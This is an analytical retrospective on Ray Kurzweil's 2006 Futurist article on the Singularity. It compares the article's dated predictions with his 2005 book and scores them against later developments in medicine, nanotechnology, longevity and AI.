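# Ray Kurzweil's "Reinventing Humanity" (The Futurist, 2006): its predictions and how they have held up

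## What the 2006 article says and where it came from

"Reinventing Humanity: The Future of Machine–Human Intelligence" is a 2006 magazine article by the American inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil. He forecasts that progress in genetics, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence (AI) will transform human life within about forty years, to the point where people merge with their machines. He calls this period the Singularity.

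Kurzweil came to forecasting through engineering. According to the magazine h+ (*Ray Kurzweil*, 2009), he was the principal developer of the first software that could read print in any typeface and of the first machine that read print aloud to blind people. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil recalls concluding in the 1970s that most inventions fail because their timing is wrong. He began modeling how fast processors, memory and communications improve so that he could design for the world as it would be a few years later.

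The World Future Society, an association of people who study the future, was founded in 1966 and launched its magazine, *The Futurist*, a year later. *The Futurist* (2006) ran Kurzweil's article as the cover story of its March–April issue. The same issue carried two pieces on similar themes, a timeline of technology to 2030 and beyond and an essay on archiving human personalities.

In a one-page introduction, *The Singularity and Human Destiny*, Patrick Tucker asks what any object would be worth if anyone could make any object, and what would become of self-discipline if people could satisfy every urge immediately. Four invited commentaries follow the article. John Smart doubts the forecasts for biology, and J. Storrs Hall expects AI sooner than Kurzweil does. Damien Broderick and Richard Eckersley write about how people would live in such a world and whether they want it. In a sidebar, Terry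 Grossman, Kurzweil's physician and his co-author on the longevity book *Fantastic Voyage*, describes how Kurzweil means to survive until the promised medicine arrives, by taking more than 200 supplement pills a day and keeping records of every meal, which go back decades. Grossman puts Kurzweil's "biological age" almost two decades below his real one, though Grossman's own clinic measured it.

According to the author's note, the article draws "in part" on *The Singularity Is Near*. This understates the overlap, since the passages on exponential growth and on danger repeat the book nearly word for word. The tone differs, however. In the book's first chapter, Kurzweil calls the Singularity "neither utopian nor dystopian". The article drops that remark and opens with an end to illness, hunger, poverty and pollution, a list much like the one on the book's jacket. *Reinventing humanity* (Kurzweil,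 2006), a web reprint dated 3 February, has a slightly different subtitle and some typing errors, and its wording differs significantly from the magazine's in two places.

### The argument

Kurzweil defines the Singularity as a period when technological change is so fast and far-reaching that it alters human existence irreversibly. The word comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a quantity grows beyond any limit, as 1/*x* does when *x* approaches zero. He uses it loosely, and concedes in the book that growth will stay finite and will only look like a rupture to people with unenhanced brains.

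Kurzweil argues that few people expect such a large change so soon because they assume progress will continue at its present rate. Linear growth is like adding six tens to get 60, while exponential growth is like multiplying them together to get a million. The book has a better illustration, in which lily pads on a lake double every few days and the owner goes on holiday while they still cover less than 1% of the water. Seven doublings multiply the pads by 128, so a lake that was 0.8% covered is full when the owner comes home.

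Kurzweil says technology grows in this way because each advance supplies better tools for making the next. He calls this the law of accelerating returns and thinks it holds above all for information technologies. He also claims that the overall pace of innovation, which he calls the "paradigm-shift rate", doubles every decade. From this he calculates that the twentieth century achieved about 20 years of progress at the speed of the year 2000, and that the twenty-first will achieve about 20,000 years of it.

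The arithmetic works if each decade is counted at the speed it reaches by its end. If the speed in 2000 is 1, the decades of the new century run at 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1,024, and ten years at each of those speeds add up to 20,460. The decades of the old century, counted backwards, run at 1, ½, ¼ and so on, which adds up to almost exactly 20. The result therefore depends on whether innovation has a single speed that doubles every decade. In the magazine, Kurzweil offers only "my models" as support. The first chapter of the book adds a chart of fifteen lists of milestones in biological and human history, on which the gaps between events shrink steadily towards the present. The chart is weak evidence, because anyone who compiles such a list remembers recent inventions in more detail than remote ones, and that alone would make the gaps shrink.

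Kurzweil expects the acceleration to reach daily life through three overlapping revolutions, in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR). The genetic revolution is based on the idea that the body runs on information, which people can learn to edit. Researchers used to look for drugs by finding substances that happened to help. He expects them to target the exact biochemical pathways behind disease and ageing, and to switch off harmful genes with RNA interference, a technique that destroys the messenger molecules carrying a gene's instructions.

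Kurzweil relies on the nanomedicine researcher Robert Freitas for the possible gain in lifespan. In the magazine feature that Tucker introduces, preventing half of all medically preventable conditions would raise life expectancy to 150 years, and preventing 99% of naturally occurring medical problems would raise it above 1,000. The web reprint has 90% instead of 99%. A rough calculation supports the magazine's figure. If lifespan is inversely proportional to the remaining hazards, halving them raises it from 75 years to 150, removing 90% raises it to only 750, and removing 99% raises it to 7,500, which is consistent with "more than 1,000".

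Kurzweil thinks that even perfected biology would have limits, and that nanotechnology could overcome them. Nanotechnology is any technology whose working parts measure less than 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre), but his hopes depend on two machines that did not exist when he wrote. The first, the molecular assembler, would build products from molecular fragments under programmed control, and his promise to end poverty depends on it. The second, the nanobot, would be a robot no bigger than a blood cell. Billions of nanobots would travel through the bloodstream, destroying pathogens and correcting errors in DNA. In the brain, they would exchange signals with neurons to create full-immersion virtual reality, a simulated environment that engages every sense from inside the nervous system.

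The remaining term, "robotics", is misleading, because Kurzweil writes that he mainly means AI in all its forms rather than humanoid machines. Above all he means strong AI, thinking ability in a computer that exceeds a human's. *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000) credits the initials GNR to Bill Joy, the cofounder of Sun Microsystems, who had warned of robots more intelligent than their makers. Kurzweil's own case hardly depends on robots having bodies, because the advantages he lists for machines are all advantages in thinking. A machine can copy what it has learned straight to another machine, whereas people have to talk. Human brains evolved to recognise faces and speech and cope less well with patterns in financial or scientific data. He also puts a brain's capacity at 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second (cps), a figure that will barely change while computers keep improving.

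These are good reasons to think that a machine with human understanding would soon surpass humans, but not that anyone will build one. To explain how one could be built, Kurzweil again relies partly on nanobots, which would scan the brain in enough detail for engineers to work out how it functions and reproduce it.

The last step in the argument is the merger of people and machines. Nanobot implants would add fast artificial connections to the brain's slow ones, let people download skills, and link minds by radio. Eventually people would leave their biological bodies and keep backups of the patterns that make up their knowledge and personality. Kurzweil admits that humans would then be "less human from a literal standpoint", but he insists on counting "nonbiological intelligence", his term for machine intelligence, as human because human civilisation would produce it and model it partly on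 the brain.

Kurzweil's merger of humans and machines is partly a prediction about implants and partly a decision about what to call human. If strong AI arrived without the implants, he could still describe the machines as part of human civilisation, but no actual person would have become cleverer or longer-lived.

### Danger and relinquishment

Kurzweil expects constructive uses of these technologies to outweigh destructive ones, but he does not think this will happen by itself. He proposes defensive technology and a limited form of what Joy had called relinquishment. In his reply to Joy, Kurzweil says the term means abandoning certain fields of research entirely, and objects that the real issue is how much to give up. People could renounce all technology, as the Unabomber Ted Kaczynski demanded, or a whole field such as nanotechnology, or only particular capabilities. Kurzweil supports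 only the last option.

In October 2005, Kurzweil and Joy (2005) criticized the US health department in *A recipe for destruction* for putting the full genome of the 1918 influenza virus in a public database. They called the genome "essentially the design of a weapon of mass destruction" and argued that publishing it was more dangerous than publishing plans for an atomic bomb, because a bomb requires plutonium or enriched uranium, while a virus requires no rare material. They thought scientists could still publish particular findings, such as a mutation that helps explain the virus's virulence, but should share the complete sequence only under security assurances.

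The other example is a rule against self-replicating machines from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation. Kurzweil explains the fear behind it in the book. He estimates that the living matter on Earth contains about 10<sup>45</sup> carbon atoms and that a replicating nanobot might need a million. Using up all that carbon would take about 10<sup>39</sup> nanobots, a number that a single nanobot could reach in 130 doublings. At 100 seconds per doubling, this would take about three and a half hours, although he thinks weeks more realistic because nanobots travel slowly.

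Kurzweil describes the rule as an agreement by nanotechnologists not to develop things that can replicate in the natural environment free of human control or override. Version 4 of the guidelines, which the Foresight Institute issued in October 2004, was already stricter. Under it, designers of molecular manufacturing systems should use no self-replicating machines at all, and should avoid them elsewhere except in approved and controlled circumstances. Any that people build should depend on materials or energy available only where somebody deliberately supplies them. Compliance is voluntary, and professionals score themselves from 0 to 5.

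Kurzweil also qualifies the rule in the book, where he wants exceptions for nanobots that would defend the planet against rogue replicators and for probes to other solar systems. The article omits both exceptions, so a reader of the magazine would not learn that his long-term defence against self-replicating machines includes other self-replicating machines.

Shortening the book for the article also muddled its call for defences. In one confusing sentence of the article, Kurzweil writes that "we are at the critical stage" for defences against nanotechnology that are not due until the late 2010s. In the book, he places the critical stage for biotechnology in the present and the need for nanotechnology defences in the late 2010s. The cut removed the more urgent warning, about biotechnology, even though the article goes on to discuss the flu genome. He leaves superintelligence outside the scheme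 because he thinks nobody can control it.

Kurzweil argues that broader limits would be ethically unjustified because too many restrictions would hold back the relief of disease and poverty. He writes that two centuries ago life expectancy for women in Sweden, the record-holding country, was about 35 years, while by 2006 Japanese women could expect almost 85. This argument will not persuade a reader who fears the dangers more than he does. The book also argues that a ban on whole fields would need a totalitarian government to enforce it, and that it would drive the work underground, into the hands of the least responsible people. Those two arguments might persuade such a reader, but the article omits them.

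### Would people want it?

Broderick, a novelist and cultural critic, accepts most of the forecast but worries about what happens if it comes true. In The Futurist's *Nanofactories, Gang Wars, and "Feelies"* (2006), he grants that cheap molecular manufacturing may end poverty, if somebody can stop portable factories from making weapons for "any child or psychopath". But people who get everything without effort may find that life has no meaning beyond local status, and he thinks young men in particular would turn to gang violence. Drugs and sensory entertainment of the kind Aldous Huxley imagined might pacify them, a prospect he calls sickening. Broderick offers no evidence for this, and he expects the Singularity's stranger effects to matter far more anyway. Still, his worry reveals a gap in the article. Kurzweil says only that work and play will both consist of creating knowledge, which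 leaves no obvious place for people who don't enjoy creating it.

Eckersley, an Australian researcher in population health, rejects the goal itself. In *Techno-Utopia and Human Values* (The Futurist, 2006), he reports that almost nobody in his audiences finds this kind of vision inspiring. In his surveys, only a fifth to a quarter of young people believed in the kind of technical fixes Kurzweil favours, while about three-quarters thought science and technology were alienating people from each other and nature. He argues that health and happiness come from close relationships, belonging and meaning, and that Kurzweil's future has almost nothing to do with these. He also doubts that early humans were miserable. Their life expectancy was low mainly because so many infants died, and those who survived often led socially and spiritually rich lives.

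The survey evidence is more mixed than it appears in print. In an online-only follow-up, Eckersley added that almost 70% of young people in his earlier research saw science and technology as the best hope for meeting future challenges. But they distrusted the people in control, and were almost twice as likely to expect governments to use new technology for surveillance as to expect it to strengthen democracy.

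Eckersley also objects that Kurzweil suggests humanity's preordained fate is to advance "until the entire universe is at our fingertips", and he asks who ordained it. The second important difference between the texts is in the sentence he quotes, where the acceleration "may continue" until then in the magazine but "will continue" in the web reprint. The printed wording makes Eckersley's reading look only slightly unfair, because in both versions Kurzweil has just written that our civilisation's intelligence "will expand outward into the rest of the universe".

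In the final piece of the magazine exchange, *Ray Kurzweil Responds to Richard Eckersley*, Kurzweil (2006) answers that two hundred years ago people had no antibiotics and no understanding of sanitation, so one infection could ruin a family. He claims that life expectancy was in the thirties "even ignoring infant mortality", and offers the early deaths of Schubert and Mozart as typical. That claim does not fit the article's own figure of 35 for Swedish women, which already includes infant deaths, as life expectancy is usually calculated. If a quarter of children die in infancy and the average lifespan is 35, the survivors live to about 47 on average. Kurzweil is also describing Europe around 1800, while Eckersley means humans before technology.

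Kurzweil's reply is stronger on relationships. He points out that telephones and the internet serve the need for connection, which Eckersley puts first, and let people form communities around shared interests instead of geography. This fairly answers the claim that technology can only isolate people, but it does not show that such communities provide the intimacy Eckersley has in mind. Kurzweil adds that electronic communication spreads democracy, and takes credit for predicting in the 1980s that it would bring down the Soviet Union. He does not mention the surveys or say who has chosen this future for everyone. He ends by saying that if Eckersley sticks to his philosophy he "won't be around for very long to influence the debate".

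## The dated predictions, compared with The Singularity Is Near

Kurzweil and Eckersley disagree about what people should want, which the passage of time can't settle. But most of the article's forecasts have dates, ranging from 2008 to the end of the century, and several of those dates had passed by December 2026. Each dated forecast has a counterpart in *The Singularity Is Near*.

| Date | Article (2006) | Book (2005) |
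|---|---|---|
| 2008 | An implant from the company MicroCHIPS, which releases drugs from tiny wells, "could be on the market" if trials go smoothly | The same, almost word for word |
| 2014 | The world makes another "20 years" of progress, counted from 2000 | The same |
| 2020 | Society feels the "full effects" of the genetic revolution | Biotechnology reaches its peak in the 2010s |
| 2021 | The world makes a further "20 years" of progress, in only seven years | The same |
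| By the 2020s | Most electronics and many machines have working parts smaller than 100 nanometres | Electronics already does |
| About 2025 | "The most important nanotechnological breakthroughs" | "Full" molecular nanotechnology |
| Mid to late 2020s | The effects of nanotechnology are "widespread and obvious" | Molecular assembly provides tools against poverty, disease and pollution in the 2020s |
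| 2020s | People change bodies at will in virtual reality that engages every sense (a caption has "by the 2030s" for a version using swarms of tiny robots outside the body) | The same, after a version for sight and sound alone in the 2010s |
| About 2029 | Strong AI | Strong AI, and a machine that passes the Turing test |
| About 2030 | Nanobots expand people's minds and link one brain to another | The same, with the first nanobot additions to the brain in the 2020s |
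| End of the 2030s | AI begins to "upstage" human intelligence | The nonbiological portion of people's thinking "begins to predominate" |
| Mid-2040s | The processing capacity of machines vastly exceeds that of brains | The same, with the Singularity in 2045 |
| 2040s | People change their physical bodies at will | The same |
| 2100 | Machine intelligence is trillions of trillions of times more powerful than unaided brains, and the century has achieved about 20,000 years of progress | The same, but for "the nonbiological portion of our intelligence" |

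Some of these predictions are much easier to check than others. Kurzweil gives a year for one company's drug implant, although his condition about trials means a delay would not necessarily prove him wrong. It is far less clear what would count as society feeling the full effects of genetics. The forecast about nanoscale parts was partly true when he made it, since he notes in the same paragraph that electronics had already gone below 100 nanometres.

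Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the Singularity comes from The Singularity Is Near, where he derives it from the price of computing. The article does not mention that year. Its subheading refers to "a radical evolution of the human species in the next 40 years", which would mean by 2046. Kurzweil uses "mid-2040s" only once, for the time when machines will have far more processing capacity than brains. In the introduction, Tucker places the Singularity within 50 years.

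### How the book arrives at 2045

The calculation compares the computing power people will buy in one year with that of all living human brains. At Kurzweil's 10<sup>16</sup> cps per brain, ten billion people have a total of 10<sup>26</sup> cps. He expects $1,000 to buy that much computing by the mid-2040s. He also expects the world to spend $1 trillion a year on computers by 2030, a billion times $1,000. A year's spending would therefore buy 10<sup>9</sup> × 10<sup>26</sup> = 10<sup>35</sup> cps, a billion times the capacity of all human brains. Kurzweil considers this change profound enough to call it the Singularity.

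Computing has to become cheaper very quickly for this to work. In the same passage, Kurzweil estimates that $1,000 will buy only 10<sup>17</sup> cps in the early 2030s, or perhaps 10<sup>20</sup> with specialised chips and spare capacity borrowed over the internet. To get from 10<sup>17</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> between 2032 and 2045, computing power per dollar must double about 30 times, or once every five months. Starting from 10<sup>20</sup>, it must double about 20 times, or once every eight months.

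Kurzweil believed that the doubling time in 2005 was about a year. If it stayed there, $1,000 would not buy 10<sup>26</sup> cps until about 2062, or 2052 from the higher starting point. The 2045 date therefore requires growth faster than ordinary exponential growth, with the doubling time itself getting shorter. Kurzweil has some grounds for expecting this, because by his figures the doubling time fell from about three years in the early 1900s to two by mid-century.

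In the book's appendix, Kurzweil gives a formula for this faster-than-exponential growth, which he says matches the data on twentieth-century computers. If *S* is the number of cps that $1,000 buys, then

log<sub>10</sub> *S* = 6 × 3.4<sup>(year − 1900)/100</sup> − 11.

By this formula, as he notes, $1,000 buys 10<sup>26</sup> cps in about 2049. For 2045 the right-hand side comes to 24.4, so $1,000 buys about 2.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> cps, and a year's spending buys 24 million times the capacity of all human brains instead of a billion times. A four-year error hardly matters in a forecast made forty years ahead, but it does mean that 2045 is a rounded guess rather than the output of a precise model.

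The starting figures are inconsistent too. For 2032, the formula gives about 10<sup>19</sup> cps per $1,000, a hundred times the lower estimate in the main text. Kurzweil also favours the higher figure in *Questions and Answers*, a summary of the book in interview form, where he predicts that $1,000 will buy a thousand brains' worth of computing by 2030. The higher figure helps his case, because following the formula's curve from 2032 to 2045 requires a doubling only about every nine months. Annual spending is "more than" $100 billion in the main text but already about $1 trillion in the appendix.

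### Why a billion?

AI Impacts, a research group that studies when advanced AI might arrive, reconstructs Kurzweil's calculation in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) and asks why the Singularity should come when new hardware reaches a billion times human capacity. By Kurzweil's figures, the computers that people buy each year in the early 2030s will already match the capacity of all living human brains. He says this will not be the Singularity because it will not yet expand intelligence profoundly. But he also says machines will get more out of the same capacity, because they share skills, remember accurately and always work at their peak. AI Impacts sees no reason why these machines would leave the world fairly undisturbed for another decade or more.

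This objection seems right, and it matters more than any error in the arithmetic. Suppose people spend $1 trillion on computers every year and prices follow the appendix's formula. A year's purchases would match the computing power of all human brains in 2026, exceed it a thousandfold in 2034 and a millionfold in 2042, and reach a billionfold only in 2049. Choosing a different multiple can therefore move the predicted Singularity by more than twenty years, and Kurzweil gives no reason for using a billion. AI Impacts suggests that a billion might make sense for setting an upper bound, a date by which something disruptive should have happened. The brain estimate has a similar effect, since Kurzweil's higher figure of 10<sup>19</sup> cps per brain would cut the multiple from a billion to a million.

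AI Impacts also points out that Kurzweil compares the computers produced in one year with all existing brains, when he should use all existing computers. This makes little difference. If production doubles every year, the output of all earlier years adds up to about as much as the latest year's, so counting every computer at most doubles the total. With faster growth, the difference is smaller.

Kurzweil's argument has a more serious gap on software. He concedes that hardware is "necessary but not sufficient" and expects the software to come from studying the brain. His evidence is that the resolution of brain scanners and the size of brain databases both double about every year, and that working models follow soon after the data. AI Impacts objects that he never uses these trends to estimate how many years the software will take, or compares them with the growth of hardware, so the software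 might not be ready in time.

In the interview summary, Kurzweil gives a date for the software, calling it "conservative" to expect effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s. But the date does not follow from the trends. A scanner with twice the resolution shows researchers more detail, but nobody knows how much detail they need to understand how a brain thinks, so nobody can say how many doublings remain.

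The calculation also doesn't measure the event it is supposed to date. In the interview summary, Kurzweil says the Singularity will begin when progress becomes too fast for unenhanced people to follow. The amount of hardware sold in a year doesn't show when that will happen, because it also depends on the software. People could keep up with progress in a world full of computers, or fall behind in one with far fewer computers running better software.

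### Twenty thousand years of progress

The dates 2014 and 2021 come from a different part of Kurzweil's theory, the doubling of the paradigm-shift rate every decade. His totals of 20 and 20,000 years of progress count each decade at its final speed, and a smooth doubling gives lower ones. If the rate in 2000 is 1 and *t* is the number of years since then, the rate at any time is 2<sup>*t*/10</sup>. Adding this up over each century gives:

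- twentieth century: (10 / ln 2) × (1 − 2<sup>−10</sup>) ≈ 14.4 years of progress
- twenty-first century: (10 / ln 2) × (2<sup>10</sup> − 1) ≈ 14,760 years of progress

Kurzweil's figures are therefore almost 40% too high, but the ratio between the centuries is 1,024 by either method. If the doubling he assumes holds ten times in a row, his claim that the new century will achieve about a thousand times as much as the old one follows.

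Smooth doubling also brings Kurzweil's two dates forward slightly, to 2012 and 2019. The first 20 years' worth of progress after 2000 would take about twelve and a half years, and the next 20 about six and a half. The following 20 years' worth would take about four and a half years, so the time does not keep halving, although Kurzweil's intervals of 14 and seven years might suggest that it does. If the halving did continue, his intervals would add up to 28 years and progress would become infinite in 2028.

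Kurzweil also writes in the book that people will make a century of progress, at today's rate, in only 25 calendar years, which is hard to reconcile with the dates he gives on the same page. Counting decade by decade gives exactly this result, with 20 years of progress in the first decade, 40 in the second and another 40 in the first half of the third. But if the world had made 40 years of progress between 2000 and 2021, it would have to make 60 more by 2025, and the rate he assumes would yield only about 20 in those four years. The article omits the 25-year claim.

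This arithmetic can't show whether the forecasts for 2014 and 2021 came true, because there is no agreed way to measure a "year of progress." In the book, Kurzweil describes the paradigm-shift rate as the rate at which people change fundamental technical approaches. To measure it, somebody would have to decide which approaches are fundamental, count how often they change, and compare that with a baseline count for the year 2000.

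Kurzweil predicted that the 14 years to 2014 would bring as much progress as 20 years at the speed of 2000, and no observation in 2014 could have shown him to be wrong. Measuring progress by a particular technology does not help, because technologies improve at very different speeds. Kurzweil estimates that the price-performance of processors doubles in about one year and the productivity of programmers in about six. At those rates, the same 14 years would contain almost 24,000 years of progress if measured by processors and about 35 if measured by programmers' productivity.

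### What changed between the book and the article

Most of the article's dates match the book's, but the events attached to them sometimes differ, and the article omits many of the book's early forecasts. In the book, Kurzweil describes a scenario for 2010 in which glasses and contact lenses contain displays and computers translate foreign speech as people hear it. He also expects virtual reality for sight and sound in the 2010s, before a version for all the senses. The article skips to the 2020s, so apart from the drug implant, it gave readers almost nothing specific to check for well over a decade.

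The article also gives less evidence than the book. Kurzweil says in the interview summary that the book has over forty graphs of exponential trends, including more than a century of computing prices. The article has none of the price charts. It gives the computing capacity of one human brain and of all human brains, but not how much computing $1,000 will buy, so readers see only half of the comparison behind the "mid-2040s" date.

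Kurzweil's wording on nanotechnology is weaker in the article than in the book. In the book, he expects "full" molecular nanotechnology, meaning working assemblers, around 2025. In the article, he expects only "the most important nanotechnological breakthroughs" by then. That is harder to test, because a working assembler would be easy to recognize, whereas a sympathetic reader could find an important breakthrough in almost any year. Judging him on this sentence alone would be too generous, though, because he also says the effects will be "widespread and obvious" by the mid to late 2020s.

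Kurzweil's date for nanotechnology also bears on his prediction for AI. He considers whether strong AI will come first and solve nanotechnology's remaining design problems, or nanotechnology will come first and provide the hardware and brain scans for strong AI. He thinks each will help the other, with nanotechnology a few years ahead. If he is wrong about nanobots, he loses one of his main reasons for expecting strong AI by 2029, though it could still arrive on time in another way.

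Hall, the commentator who expects AI sooner, argued in 2006 that computers powerful enough for strong AI already existed, though they were expensive, and that ordinary brain imaging was beginning to reveal the general layout of the brain's processes. He thought the breakthroughs that would let expert programs learn for themselves "could happen easily in the next decade", without scanning individual neurons.

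### Strong AI in 2029, "upstaging" ten years later

The article seems to contradict itself about when AI will surpass people. Kurzweil expects strong AI, meaning machines that exceed human thinking, around 2029, but he also writes that AI will "begin to upstage our human intelligence" only at the end of the 2030s.

In the corresponding sentence of the book, the change at the end of the 2030s is that "the nonbiological portion of our thinking begins to predominate". Kurzweil is describing people with nanobots in their brains, whose artificial connections come to do more of their thinking than their neurons do. The article turns this into a contest between machines and people. His forecast for 2100 changes in the same way, from "the nonbiological portion of our intelligence" in the book to "computational or mechanical intelligence" in the article. These changes make the article easier to read,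 but they obscure his central idea that humans and machines will merge.

The book also explains the delay, which the article does not. Kurzweil expects a machine to pass the Turing test around 2029, meaning that a judge who converses with it cannot tell it from a person. He compares such a machine to an average educated human, and argues that a hundred people taken from a shopping mall and told to improve human intelligence would not get very far, even if they could think faster and remember more. A hundred scientists and engineers would do better, and machines equivalent to a thousand or a million of them would eventually cause a rapid acceleration. He therefore expects an "era of consolidation" after 2029, in which machines make rapid gains, before the billionfold expansion of the mid-2040s.

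This is a reasonable answer to the idea that AI would start to improve itself explosively on the day it matched a human, but a less convincing reason for a gap of some fifteen years. Because machines can copy what other machines have learned, the first one with an engineer's skills could soon be followed by a million others. Kurzweil doesn't say which part of the process would take until the 2040s, and the length of the gap seems to come from the hardware calculation.

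The book does not entirely remove the conflict over dates either. In its fourth chapter, Kurzweil predicts that the nonbiological portion will predominate "by the 2030s", but in the sixth he predicts that it will only begin to predominate at the end of that decade. His definition of strong AI also varies. In the article and the book, strong AI exceeds human intelligence, but in the interview summary it is "artificial intelligence at the human level". This affects how to judge the forecast for 2029, since a machine as capable as an ordinary educated person would meet the summary's definition but not the article's. If machines surpass people in general by 2029, Kurzweil will have been right about strong AI, but the article's date for "upstaging" will be about ten years too late.

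## Genetics, medicine and nanotechnology since 2006

The forecasts for medicine and nanotechnology include the article's earliest checkable dates. Whether they count as correct depends heavily on how strictly one reads them, as Kurzweil's older predictions show. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) reviewed 147 predictions for 2009 from his 1990s book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He rated 115 as entirely correct and 12 as "essentially correct", a combined 86%, and three as wrong.

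Outsiders rated the same book's predictions much lower. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, asked nine volunteers to judge them. Of their ratings, 42% were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false. For a second group of volunteers, the figures were 30% and 57%. Armstrong later had 34 people judge the book's predictions for 2019. More than half of their ratings were outright "false", and about a quarter were true or weakly true.

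Much of the gap comes from dates and wording. Kurzweil counts a prediction as essentially correct if it was only a few years from coming true, because the book assigned its predictions to decades. He also predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery. He counts this as true because people carried phones in their pockets and clipped iPods to their sleeves, though few readers in 1999 would have understood the prediction that way.

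Armstrong also divided the text into 172 predictions, while Kurzweil counted 147. One volunteer recalled marking as false the prediction that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, and as true the next one, that local roads would still be mostly conventional. A safe prediction like the second counts as much as a bold one, so none of these percentages measures foresight very well. More usefully, one reader of the results thought Kurzweil overestimated changes in hardware and biology but did much better on software.

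The verdicts below hold each forecast to its own date and to the ordinary meaning of its words:

- **Met:** what Kurzweil described existed by the date, on the scale he implied.
- **Partly met:** a substantial part of it did.
- **Missed:** it did not, even if it arrived a few years later.
- **Not yet due:** the period was still running in December 2026.
- **Cannot be scored:** no observation could settle the matter.

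### The drug implant of 2008

MicroCHIPS grew out of research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the 1990s. Its implant stores single doses of a drug in sealed reservoirs with caps of platinum and titanium. A small electric current melts a cap and releases the dose, either on a schedule or in response to a radio signal.

According to MIT News, the human trial on which Kurzweil's 2008 date depended began only in January 2011, in Denmark. Seven women aged 65 to 70 carried the chips for four months and received the osteoporosis drug teriparatide from them. (The review *Microchips in Medicine* gives the number as eight.) The implants delivered doses comparable to those from injections, with less variation, and bone formation was similar to that of patients who had daily injections.

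The article also used the word "nanoscale" loosely. Kurzweil wrote that the device had "hundreds of nanoscale wells", but the chips in the Danish trial had 20 wells, each about the size of a pinprick and thousands of times wider than the 100-nanometre limit for the nanoscale.

Twenty doses replace less than three weeks of daily injections, so the company set out to build a chip that could hold hundreds, but it never brought one to market. Daré Bioscience's *Contraceptive Program Supported by up to $20.5 Million in Grant Funding* (2019) announced that Daré, a women's health company, had acquired the firm and would continue developing the implant as a contraceptive that a woman could control wirelessly. In 2025, MedPath still described the implant as preclinical, after $37.8 million in grants. Daré Bioscience (2026) listed it in March among the programmes that depend entirely on grant funding.

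The forecast was wrong. Kurzweil had made it conditional on smooth trials, and the trial did go well, but it started three years after the device was supposed to be on sale. He also suggested that a later version could act as an artificial pancreas. US regulators first approved automatic insulin delivery for people with diabetes in 2016, but it uses a pump and a glucose sensor worn on the body rather than a chip full of drugs.

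### Genetic medicine by 2020

Kurzweil's forecast that society would feel the "full effects" of the genetic revolution by 2020 relied partly on RNA interference. Drugs that work this way are short double strands of RNA that match the messenger RNA from one gene. Inside the cell, a group of proteins uses one of the strands to find and cut the matching messengers, so the cell makes much less of that gene's protein. Because the gene itself stays intact, the effect fades and patients need further doses.

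Gene therapy adds genetic material. Doctors may deliver a working copy of a gene inside a disabled virus, or remove some of the patient's cells, alter them and put them back. Many of the newer cancer treatments use the second method, giving immune cells a gene that makes them attack the tumour.

Gene therapy and RNA interference have both produced approved medicines. Citeline's *Gene, Cell, & RNA Therapy Landscape Report* (2026) lists every approved product worldwide with the year of its first approval. Regulators had approved two gene therapies before Kurzweil's article appeared, 13 by the end of 2020 and 45 by mid-2026. They approved the first RNA-interference drug in 2018, and had approved four by the end of 2020 and eight by mid-2026.

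Most of these drugs help few people. Of the 45 gene therapies, 24 treat cancers and most of the others treat rare inherited disorders. Plozasiran, one of the latest RNA-interference drugs, treats a disease that affects about 6,500 people in the United States, according to Fierce Pharma's *Arrowhead strikes true with 1st FDA approval, but Ionis competition looms*. Inclisiran is the main exception because it treats high cholesterol, which is common.

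Researchers developed the gene-editing tool CRISPR in 2012, six years after Kurzweil's article. The first medicine to use it, Casgevy, was approved in 2023 for sickle cell disease and thalassaemia, two inherited blood disorders. Doctors collect the patient's blood stem cells, and technicians cut a stretch of DNA that keeps the fetal form of haemoglobin switched off. The patient then has chemotherapy to make room for the edited cells, which produce fetal haemoglobin in place of the faulty adult kind. The treatment is long and expensive, so it seems unlikely to become widespread quickly.

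Messenger RNA vaccines did spread quickly. They give cells temporary instructions for making a piece of a virus, so that the immune system learns to recognise it. Regulators authorised the first two, against COVID-19, in December 2020, and people around the world received billions of doses. These vaccines are the best evidence for Kurzweil's forecast, although his article does not mention them, and their authorisation came within weeks of his deadline.

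Kurzweil's forecast did not come true, although the techniques he singled out do work. He expected the "full effects" of a revolution that would bring the "virtual elimination of disease", and one great success against one disease is far from that.

### How long people live

If medicine had come close to eliminating disease, people would be living much longer. Japan's health ministry put life expectancy for women at 85.8 years in 2006 and 87.1 in 2024. For Japanese men, it rose from 79.0 to 81.1. Overall life expectancy in the United States was 77.7 years in 2006 and 79.0 in 2024, after a steep fall and recovery during the pandemic. Japanese women and Americans each gained about 1.3 years over the 18-year period, or less than a month per year.

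There is a mathematical reason why gains are so slow. The estimates that Kurzweil took from Freitas, of 150 years and then more than 1,000, make sense only if the risk of dying stays the same throughout life. In reality an adult's risk doubles about every eight years. If *a* is a constant, the risk at age *x* is roughly

*a* × 2<sup>*x*/8</sup>.

Halving this risk gives *a* × 2<sup>(*x* − 8)/8</sup>, which is the present risk of somebody eight years younger. A treatment that prevented half of all deaths at every age would therefore add about eight years to life, not 75. Preventing 99% of them would divide the risk by 100, or about 2<sup>6.6</sup>, and add some 53 years, taking life expectancy to about 130 rather than 1,000. To extend life further, medicine would have to slow ageing itself, so that the risk no longer doubled every eight years.

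The demographer S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in the journal Nature Aging in 2024. They studied deaths between 1990 and 2019 in the United States, Hong Kong and eight countries with very long-lived populations, and found that improvements in life expectancy had slowed. They think that more than 15% of women and 5% of men are unlikely to reach 100, and call radical life extension implausible this century unless someone finds a way to slow ageing markedly.

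That exception matters because Kurzweil expects ageing to be slowed. The idea is not absurd, since the drug rapamycin lengthens the lives of mice by about a tenth or more. But no drug has yet been shown to do the same in humans, and none of the 45 approved gene therapies treats ageing.

### Smart's objection

In The Futurist's *Technology and Human Enhancement* (2006), John Smart, president of the Acceleration Studies Foundation and one of the original commentators, agreed with Kurzweil that computing would keep accelerating but thought him too optimistic about biotechnology. Smart expected people to push human capacities to their natural limits in the coming decades, but he saw no prospect of exceeding those limits in any reasonable time, because biology is "far too frail, slow, complex, and well defended". He added that by the time anyone could improve the body substantially, people would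 prefer the more interesting possibilities that technology offered outside it.

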